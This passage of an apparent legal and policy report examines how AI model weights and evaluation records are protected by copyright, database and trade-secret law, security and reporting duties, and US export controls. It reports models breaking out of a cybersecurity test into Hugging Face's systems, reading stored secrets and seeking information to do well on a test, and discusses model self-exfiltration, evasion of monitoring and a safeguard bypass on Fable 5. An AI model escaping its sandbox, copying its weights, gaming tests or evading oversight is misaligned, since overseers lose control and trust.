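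The same court ruled against Suno, an American music generator, on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some detail. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* says the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany.

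These rulings conflict less if a model can be a copy of some works and not others. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) says a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. By that definition, a model is a copy only of the works it has memorised. A model is more likely to have memorised a famous lyric that appears on thousands of websites than one photograph among millions.

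American courts have not settled whether model weights are copies of the works used in training. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), an expert in *Kadrey v. Meta* could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, and the judge did not analyse the weights as copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that under current law courts will most likely find a copy only if the work is easy to extract in outputs, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers in several such cases, including *Kadrey*. A test based on ease of extraction could treat identical weights differently, because a filter on a closed service can block a lyric, while someone with the file can remove the filter.

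The Court of Justice of the European Union may not resolve the conflict soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on 3 November 2026 to declare both questions about training inadmissible. According to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), one reason was that nobody had shown that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles.

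If the Munich view prevails, songwriters will have some control over where a developer may keep its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model to a server in Germany might also be making an unlawful copy. People whose personal data a model has memorised may have comparable claims under privacy law.

### The EU database right

Since 1996, EU law has given a separate right to anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The right lasts 15 years and lets the maker forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of those contents. It requires no creativity, so it looks promising as a way to protect model weights.

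EU law defines a database as a collection of independent elements that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. Weights can be accessed individually, because software can find any single weight in a file, but their independence is harder to show. The Court of Justice said in *OPAP* that elements are independent if they can be separated without affecting their value, and a weight is useful only in combination with the others.

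In response, the Wolters Kluwer article cites a later case, *Verlag Esterbauer*, in which the court accepted a topographical map as a database. The court relied on the value of the extracted material to any interested third party, not just to a typical user. The comparison seems weak to the extent that it depends on single weights, because a single weight is not informative on its own, whereas the position of one path on a map is useful to a cyclist. Whole layers or adapters have some separate value because developers reuse them, so a court might accept those as the elements of a database.

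The investment must also go into collecting material that already exists. The Court of Justice held in a dispute over horse-racing data that spending on creating the contents does not count, and training appears to create the weights. The article suggests instead that the numbers already exist in the training data and that training only organises them. If courts accepted that, almost any calculation could count as collection, leaving little distinction between collecting data and creating it.

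If weights qualified for the database right, a substantial new investment in changing them would start another 15-year term of protection. A developer that kept retraining its model might never lose protection for the current version. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so Mistral in Paris could benefit but a company based only in the United States or China could not.

Unlike model weights, an evaluation record meets the independence requirement, because each question or transcript makes sense by itself. A collection of existing puzzles may also meet the investment requirement, which covers the work of collecting material but not of creating it. Transcripts are harder to protect because evaluators produce them by running the test, although the evaluators could argue that they are recording a model's existing behaviour, as a scientist records measurements.

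| Data | Trade secret | Copyright | EU database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Open weights | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Private test questions | Yes | Yes, if people wrote them | Possible for a collection of existing questions |
| Elicitation methods | Yes, while secret | Wording only | Unlikely |
| Transcripts | Yes, while secret | Human-written parts | Possible, but evaluators may count as creating them |
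| Scores | Disputed if secrecy only avoids embarrassment | Not as individual facts | Possible for a large collection |
| Threat model and conclusions | Often, while secret | Yes | Unlikely |

### Distillation

All three rights are weaker against distillation, because the distiller trains a student model on the teacher model's answers without access to its weights. Copyright helps little, since those answers may have no human author and the student contains none of the teacher's weights. Developers are also in an awkward position if they argue in one court that their models contain no copies of the books they were trained on, and in another that a student model copies theirs.

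Trade secret law is less clear. Both the American and European statutes allow reverse engineering, so a buyer may study a product to find out how it works. Asking a chatbot questions resembles that, and an answer that any customer can get is not secret. However, the American statute lists misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, so a distiller that opens accounts under false names is in a worse position than one that uses its own name.

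The scale of the extraction may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from Compulife's free website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about millions of model answers. But the program had copied part of a secret database behind Compulife's website. A model's answers are not stored before a customer asks for them, so the developer would have to identify some other secret that the distiller obtained. Hidden reasoning would be a good candidate if the distiller tricked the model into revealing it.

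The most straightforward claim is breach of contract. Leading developers' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so someone who obtains the outputs from a customer may be free to train on them. An American developer may also struggle to collect damages from a customer company in China, and closing the customer's accounts is often the only practical remedy.

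These weaknesses became a political issue in 2026. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot check, and don't measure how much the exchanges contributed to any of the resulting models.

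In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill under which the government would identify foreign actors that extract key technical features of closed American models, and could sanction them. The companies around Ding were treated similarly. Under the bill, developers would not have to prove a trade secret in court, but officials would need a way to tell large-scale distillation from heavy ordinary use, and the best evidence would come from the accused company's competitors.

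### Rights that only the owner can use

These laws let owners protect their investment but do not require them to. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and suggested that the uploader credit the company. Mistral was free to respond this mildly. Owners may also sell their weights or publish them, as Moonshot did with K3.

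A careless owner risks losing its trade secret, but trade secret law does not fine it for endangering the public. If a criminal group steals poorly guarded weights and uses them to shut down a hospital, the developer can sue the thieves for the value of the model. The hospital has no claim against the thieves or the developer under any of the three rights, and would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

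### How trade secrecy hides evaluation results, and what whistleblowers may disclose

Without a disclosure rule, a developer can keep a bad result private by not publishing it, whether or not it is a trade secret. Trade secrecy matters when someone else wants to reveal the result. The developer can sue an employee or outside evaluator who reveals it, and can cite trade secrecy when a regulator or court asks for the record. Statutes that require publication often let companies redact trade secrets. Employment contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their vested shares for criticising the company.

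The Defend Trade Secrets Act has an exception for whistleblowers. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or include it in a court document filed under seal. The exception does not cover disclosures to journalists. It is also uncertain how early in a lawsuit a defendant can use the exception to have a claim dismissed. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had given company documents to his lawyer to report wrongdoing, and a federal court refused to dismiss the company's claim before examining the facts.

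The exception requires a suspected violation of law, which leaves a serious gap for dangerous-capability evaluations. A tester might find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer might plan to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the exception may not cover the tester's report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But the Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers on other teams who see the results, have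 to rely on more general whistleblower law.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive is broader. It protects someone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and does not specify who must receive the information. Releasing a model after an alarming test might count as wrongdoing even if it is legal, but a tester could not be sure of that before disclosing the information. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation and normally requires them to report internally or to an authority before going public, unless there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act.

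Under any of these laws, a tester is safer disclosing only the result that shows the danger than copying the entire record. A regulator can then demand the rest, if it has that power. The tester also avoids spreading working attack methods, which could harm the people the disclosure is meant to protect.

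## Duties to secure weights and report their loss

Trade secret law protects a developer's weights only if the developer guards them, but it does not require the developer to do so. Some newer laws treat weights as dangerous and require the developer to protect them and report certain losses, whatever its commercial interest. The main ones are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A voluntary Code of Practice explains the AI Act's requirements in more detail.

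### The record of thefts

No theft of a frontier developer's weights has been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found none as of December 2025, and the security failures made public since then did not involve stolen weights. Meta's first LLaMA model and Mistral's Miqu were leaked, but both leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems, in the most serious breach of the year. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Axios mentions no stolen weights, but stored secrets typically include the passwords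 and keys a thief would need to reach the weights.

In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale through distillation, which does not involve stealing the weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Ordinary espionage is also a concern. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about "individuals seeking employment under false identities".

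The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and one that does notice may have no duty to tell anyone.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study cited earlier for training costs. Each level describes the attacker a developer should be able to stop.

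| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
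| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold between levels 3 and 4, and a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the top level and cites US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, for radio-shielded enclosures and for limiting stray electromagnetic signals.

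On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes this to two unnamed people and adds that Anthropic disputes how the assessments have been characterised, because RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and says that no frontier developer can stop them. The disagreement is therefore about whether Anthropic fully reaches level 3, and nobody involved seems to think that it reaches level 4.

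### What developers promise

Developers' public commitments differ in which attackers they name and when they take effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Anthropic's current safeguards are designed to stop most criminals but not the strongest states. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended different RAND security levels for different dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind also warned that one company's security is much less effective if its competitors don't match it, since thieves can target the least secure developer.

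Other promises depend on a future finding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to adopt measures based on RAND's advice "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. These measures would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The assessment gave this developer 0% for quantitative security thresholds because its thresholds were not quantitative.

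Companies have also taken practical steps that they were not required to promise. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab building. These measures address insiders and spies, whom encryption alone would not stop, but they do not show what level of attack the companies could withstand.

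### The EU's security duty

The AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure that holds them. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

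The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. A developer that does not sign it still has the duty, but must show in another way that its protection is adequate. The chairs who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Signatories to the Code must name the attackers that their security should stop, including at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines those threats as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This is nearly word for word RAND's description of a level 3 attacker, so the Code sets a minimum close to level 3. It lets developers decide whether their models are capable enough to interest a state.

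An appendix to the Code requires the developer to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and check the backgrounds of staff who could access them. The developer must also isolate the models, because the Code treats a model that copies its own weights as an insider threat. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The Code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the duty should cover a version that evaluators have retrained to stop refusing requests.

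The duty ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. If open models are six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, the duty to secure a particular model could lapse within a year of its release. Letting the duty lapse makes sense when the open model can do the same harm, but a closed model might be weaker than an open model such as Kimi K3 at most things and still be better at attacking browsers. The Code does not say how to compare models, but it does say that readers should interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which suggests comparing dangerous abilities rather than average ability.

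A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration to include access by any unauthorised actor, so an ordinary theft by a human should count. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that a theft nobody has yet exploited falls outside the Act's definition. The Code's express mention of weights makes that argument weak, but it would be better to remove the doubt.

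### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act sets no minimum standard for that security, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

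Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, must be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury", because only then is it a "critical safety incident". Suppose a foreign agency copied a model's weights in March and used them in an attack that injured hospital patients in September. The developer would not have had to report the theft in March, when investigators might still have traced the copy. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life would not have applied either, because it also covers only critical safety incidents.

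The act sets a lower threshold for reporting a model that steals its own weights than for reporting a person who steals them. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident can be reportable without any injury, provided the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it. If a person copied the same weights, the theft would not be reportable until someone was hurt.

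Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the act's civil penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. For those developers, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered the theft or escape of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amended version largely follows California's definitions, so it probably excludes thefts that have not yet injured anyone, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

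| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Models | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Similar to California |
| Security duty | Stop named attackers, at least near RAND level 3 | Describe security and follow the description (large developers) | Similar to California |
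| Reportable loss of weights | Exfiltration, probably even without injury | Only if death or bodily injury results | Probably the same as California |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if life is at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours |
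| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Federal law does not appear to have displaced either state's act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot displace a state statute; that requires Congress or a court. In July 2026 federal policy still consisted largely of voluntary measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and mandatory testing existed only in proposed bills.

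Investor protection law can require a developer to disclose the theft of its model weights. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the theft of its best model would almost certainly be material. Private developers have no such duty, and the rule is meant to inform investors, not to help contain a stolen model.

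### Help from the US government

States can spend far more on an attack than most companies can justify spending on defence. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, responds to this by directing the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. The memorandum does not set a security level for companies.

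For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and industry leaders, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, followed by better sharing of threat information and incident reports. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence with developers, adapt personnel vetting to AI work, and pay for protections that make no commercial sense for a single company. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the recommendations could bring it business. This financial interest is a reason for caution about the proposals for more audits and testing, but it matters less for deterrence, which only a government can provide.

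Deterrence also requires the government to know about thefts. Under California's rule, a developer could discover that a foreign state had taken its weights and have no duty to tell the officials who are supposed to respond.

### Describing security or reaching a set level

California requires developers to describe their security, while the EU expects them to reach a certain standard. A duty to describe is inexpensive and adapts easily to new technology. Customers and journalists can use the descriptions to compare companies, and a false one can bring a penalty. But the duty encourages vagueness, because a company that promises to stop state hackers breaks its own framework if it fails, when it would probably have kept a promise to take "appropriate measures". Companies can also redact details from the published version to protect their cybersecurity, and some of those redactions will be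 necessary.

The obvious objection to a set level is that tighter security could be very expensive for the companies, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes in its account of the *Financial Times* findings. This objection is not very convincing at level 3, since a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and its owner already has a strong reason to keep criminals out. It is much stronger at levels 4 and 5. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that developers could do much more and should be required to, Faisal reports. Companies tend to underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, while other people bear the rest. This is a good argument for a legal duty and, at the highest levels, for public money.

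Security also slows research. If a scientist needs a colleague's approval to open a checkpoint, or cannot move it to another cluster, an experiment that took an afternoon may take a week. Developers can reduce this delay, but not eliminate it, by running most experiments on small models and keeping the strictest rules for the most capable weights. The Code also lets them increase protection in stages as a model improves. A common rule keeps careful developers from falling behind careless ones under the same law, but it does nothing about competitors abroad.

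Requiring a fixed level of security favours large companies, which can spread the cost of guards, vetting and special hardware over more revenue. California avoids this by exempting smaller companies from the framework duty, but a model's value to a thief does not depend on its developer's revenue, and a small company with a very capable model may be the easiest target. It would be better to base the duty on the model's capabilities and let small developers rent secure facilities run by a cloud provider or government.

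Verification is the hardest problem. The dispute over Anthropic's rating shows how little outsiders can establish without access to a company's systems, and the company has an interest in rating itself generously. The EU's Code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer lacks the expertise, and then only "as appropriate". A legal minimum would need inspectors who can see the systems and try to break into them.

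No developer could obey a law that demanded level 5 immediately. Requiring level 3 now, with independent testing, seems reasonable for any closed model with dangerous capabilities that open models lack. Level 4 should follow for the most dangerous models once governments have provided the help it requires. A duty to report thefts need not wait for these security requirements. Filing a confidential report within a few days takes very little effort, and California could require one by removing the words about death and bodily injury. Lawmakers would still have to exclude trivial alerts, and the EU's test of reasonable likelihood is a good model for doing so.

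### Whether these duties cover evaluation records

These duties mostly do not cover evaluation records. The EU's security commitment protects models and their infrastructure, and California's framework rule mentions only weights. If someone stole a file of working methods for getting past a model's safeguards, neither would clearly require a report. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes a model's "associated assets" but does not explain the phrase, and a court might well limit it to things needed to run the model.

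The Code requires developers to write a detailed description of their evaluations, keep it for at least ten years after a model's release, and give it to the AI Office on request. It also requires outside evaluators to have "appropriate" information security. The Code therefore comes closer to imposing a duty to secure evaluation records on outside evaluators than on the developers that store them.

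This gap matters because evaluation material has already been a target of theft. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for information that would help them do well on a test. Leaking a test's answers makes its results unreliable, and people can use leaked attack methods to do harm.

A security duty for records should specify those parts and exclude the scores and conclusions, so that developers do not get a new excuse to withhold embarrassing results.

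## Export control of weights and of access to models

A duty to secure weights protects against theft but does not stop a developer from deliberately sending them to another country. Export control can, because it lets a government decide which goods, software and information may leave the country and who may receive them. The United States has tried to apply it to frontier models in two ways. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export-control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it never enforced the category and formally abolished it in November 2026. In June 2026 the department restricted access to two Anthropic models by sending the company a letter, then lifted the restriction after 18 days.

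### How American export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the U.S. export control system for these items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover most civilian goods, software and technology from the United States, and some foreign products made with American technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design file or a manufacturing method.

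A company that wants to export something first looks for it on a control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry and the destination together determine whether the company needs a licence. The company must also check the recipient and the purpose, because some buyers and some military uses require a licence even for ordinary items. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the company must request one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a presumption of denial for some items.

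Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows such technology to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, but frontier developers employ many people who are neither. The regulations also cover sending an item from one foreign country to another (a re-export) and handing it to someone else within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer).

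BIS can also act without changing the list, by sending a single company an is-informed letter telling it that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that NVIDIA received such letters in 2025 about exports to China. A letter is much faster than a new regulation because it takes effect immediately. But it can stay confidential, so other companies may not learn what the government objected to.

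### The 2025 category for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created Export Control Classification Number 4E091 for model weights. The category covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The Bureau chose computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

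A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have reviewed applications for most destinations with a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that even one copy reaching a terrorist group could put national security at extreme risk.

BIS gave much easier terms to 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those countries or in the United States could have received the weights without a licence and stored them in most other countries, though not in China or other places under an American arms embargo. They would have had to meet security conditions for storing the weights, but BIS postponed those conditions until January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. An American cloud company could therefore have run a closed model in a secure data centre in India, and Indian customers could have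 used it over the internet. An Indian company that wanted the weights would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one.

The rule also exempted foreign employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement. BIS was trying to control where model weights were stored, and the rule placed no new restriction on using models through apps or programming interfaces.

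American jurisdiction extended to some weights made by foreign developers. For example, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that trained a large closed model on NVIDIA chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Saudi Arabia. The rule relied on the fact that nearly everyone who trained at this scale used chips that depended on American technology.

Three exclusions narrowed the category:

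- It did not cover published weights, whatever their size. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.
- Someone could train published weights further and keep the result closed without a licence. The extra training could use up to 2×10^25 operations, or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
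- It did not cover closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a weaker model than the one they could download.

Under the last exclusion, the threshold would have risen as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 4×10^26 operations, a developer could have exported any closed model trained with fewer operations, and could have added up to 10^26 operations to published weights. The EU's Code of Practice similarly limits its security duty.

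BIS explained this exclusion in terms of a model's power, but the legal text based it on the number of operations used in training. BIS acknowledged that closed developers have private methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. A closed model trained more efficiently could therefore have been more capable than the best open model and still have escaped control. Distillation might also have let developers avoid the threshold. The count excluded the collection and curation of training data, so a developer could have argued that the computation a teacher model used to write examples did not add to the student's total.

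### Rescission in two stages

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American allies. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. When the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still included a category for closed weights, though the government's policy was not to enforce it.

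The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, made the rescission formal. It removed ECCN 4E091, along with the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and several licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept both an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide scope of American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad. The provision on weights trained abroad depended on ECCN 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything.

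Closed weights are now subject to much the same export controls as ordinary unlisted goods. A developer would still need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to many of the companies on American blacklists, or to a military intelligence agency in China or Russia. But it could probably give a copy of its best model to a private company in Brazil without a licence. This is a serious gap, because that company might have poor security. The main protection against such a transfer is currently the developer's commercial interest in keeping its weights secret.

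### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. HSF Kramer describes it as essentially Mythos with safeguards added. Mythos is a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand. Amazon researchers then found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon raised the matter with the government. Administration officials say Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

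On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

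Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

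If so, the shutdown took a useful tool from defenders while denying attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and a demonstration on easy flaws does not show how much someone could do with a better prompt. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. These questions are hard to answer without the evaluation record.

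On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the restriction, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the listed organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under the full restriction. Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place, but he kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

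On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide from the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had clearance to release it to US organisations and would coordinate with the government on adding foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the legal restriction ended.

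The episode worried countries that depend on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied states lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that these states negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a backup. Abruptly restricting a closed American model may so push foreign customers towards open Chinese models, over which the US government has even less control.

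Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. This could let it block only foreigners next time, but it would have to check the identities of many people who have done nothing suspicious.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the act's process for identifying such technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice, and if not, on what basis it could skip that process. The word "interim" suggests some room to act before completing the process in an emergency, but an indefinite restriction without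 any published reasons is harder to defend.

The other power lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis. But the provision names particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the letter applied the same licence requirement to every foreigner in the world, including Canadians living in Canada.

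The government's best reply is that it can be very hard to tell who is behind an online account, and Chinese companies have used subsidiaries in other countries to buy restricted chips. That could justify checking foreign customers or banning anonymous accounts, but it is a weaker reason to restrict foreign employees whom Anthropic had already identified and could supervise.

Both grounds also apply only if export law can control the models. Weights fit the definition of technology reasonably well, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so the government would have to identify that item, and the letter did not.

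### Whether remote access is an export

The main objection to treating model access as a deemed export is that Anthropic's customers send questions and get text back, but never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on whether this exchange "releases" the model to the user, as a deemed export requires.

BIS's past positions suggest that giving someone remote access to a model is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau considered it a service, rather than an export, to let customers use software remotely, as long as they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because the technology must actually be revealed. The AI Diffusion Rule also did not restrict online access, even though its purpose was to keep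 the most advanced models from dangerous users.

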